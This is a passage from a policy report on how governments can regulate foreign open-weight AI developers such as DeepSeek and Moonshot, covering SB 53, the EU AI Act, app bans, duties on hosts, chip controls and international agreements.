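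An earlier dispute concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused the company of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to the National Law Review, only the attorney general can take such a complaint to court, so how much the law binds a company depends partly on the priorities of one elected official.

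### A foreign developer that sells into the market

A government can reach a foreign company through whatever the company has in the country, such as customers, an app, a bank account or an office. The 2025 restrictions on DeepSeek's chatbot app show the extent of this reach.

| Authority | Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | The app had already left Italian app stores a day earlier |
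| South Korea's privacy commission | February 2025 | Had DeepSeek suspend new downloads | Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices |
| Australian government | February 2025 | Barred the app from federal government devices | Private use continued |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | The decision passed to the two app stores |

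DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, but the authority rejected the argument. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, after the authority asked DeepSeek how it used personal data, so the order didn't cause its removal. South Korea achieved more because DeepSeek changed its behaviour to keep its Korean users.

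These measures concerned privacy and government security, and none of them applied to the model itself. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. In the week of the Italian order, Microsoft and Amazon both began offering R1 to their cloud customers. In February the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons. For privacy this was a reasonable outcome, because data sent to an American host doesn't go to China. If the worry had been a dangerous ability, the restrictions would have achieved nothing, because anyone could still get the model.

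The EU gained stronger tools on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. For Moonshot, the maximum would be €15 million, a serious sum for a company of its size if the Commission could collect it.

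Four months is too short for a contested case to finish, so the record doesn't yet show how the Commission will use these powers. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a later deadline that applies to R1 but not to Kimi K3.

### A foreign developer that only publishes weights

If Moonshot closed its app, refused foreign customers and only posted its weights online, the EU's AI Act would still apply on paper, because it counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU, whether or not the weights are open.

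In practice the Commission could do little to enforce its rules. A company with no European income or assets can ignore a fine, and Chinese courts are unlikely to collect it for the Commission. An order to withdraw the model would arrive after people had copied it. American states have a further problem because their courts generally require some deliberate connection between the defendant and the state, and posting a file that Californians can download may not be enough.

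California is testing a related idea against publishers of computer files for making guns. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General alleges that the defendants offered over 150 designs for firearms and prohibited accessories to "anyone with access to the Internet, including in California". If the state wins, the case would show that a publisher within reach of an American court can be responsible for what people download, though it wouldn't help much against a publisher in Beijing.

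Only the Chinese government has direct power over whether Moonshot publishes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, acknowledged to Mission Local that countless open models were already freely available and that many came from overseas.

### A local company that hosts the weights

Hosts such as Hugging Face, Microsoft and Amazon have offices, staff and assets in the United States and Europe, so courts can order them to remove a model or cut off a customer. But hosts usually have no duty for a court to enforce. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. On the crude estimate that K3 took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a host would need about 5 × 10^24, nearly as much as Moonshot is thought to have used to train K2.5. Under one stricter rule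 in the guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution.

Hosts matter most for the biggest models. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, about the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Most criminals and hobbyists would find it easier to rent the model from a host than to run it themselves. Smaller models, like the one in the Ukrainian case, need only one or two good desktop machines.

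### Measures when the developer is out of reach

Duties on hosts and on deployers, the companies that build products on a model, follow from this. A host could have to identify customers who use the most capable models heavily, watch for attacks, and keep a model offline until somebody has tested it. Such duties would cover an open-weight model from any country, whether or not its developer cooperated. The main objection is that careful hosts would bear the burden while attackers moved to a host abroad or to their own machines. It is strong for small models but weaker for a model the size of K3, at least until chips improve or somebody distils K3 into a smaller model.

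Governments can also refuse to buy products built on models that haven't passed a test, extending the bans on DeepSeek's app on official devices. They don't need jurisdiction over the developer to do this, and large suppliers often meet the same standard for all their customers. But attackers don't sell to governments, so procurement rules mainly protect the buyer from a faulty or compromised model. Rules based on nationality instead of test results will also exclude Chinese models that run safely on local servers.

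Chip controls act earlier, by limiting the computing power available for training. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the American lead in computing power has presumably helped keep Chinese models some months behind. But efficient training weakens the controls. A thousand chips, each running perfectly at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 67 days to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. Real chips are less efficient, so training might take several thousand, but that would still be a small number to smuggle or rent abroad. The controls also don't affect model weights that are already public.

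An agreement with China is the only measure that could bind Moonshot and Z.ai before they publish their models. The Chinese government can make its companies test a model for hacking or biological dangers first, and it has its own reasons to worry about weapons that anyone can download. But each government would suspect the other of exempting its favoured companies, and neither can easily check what happens inside the other's laboratories. An agreement limited to published weights would be easier to verify, because anyone can download and test them. It still wouldn't bind a new developer based in a third country.

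Stronger defences work regardless of who built the model or where. They include repairing software with the best models before others have similar ones, replacing old systems in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If several measures are affordable, stronger defences should come first, since they still work when all the others fail. The main objection is that they take time, because many users install repairs late. A small hospital may take months to update equipment that a large bank would update overnight. The defences also need funding, and governments may not be able to tax the companies whose models make them necessary.
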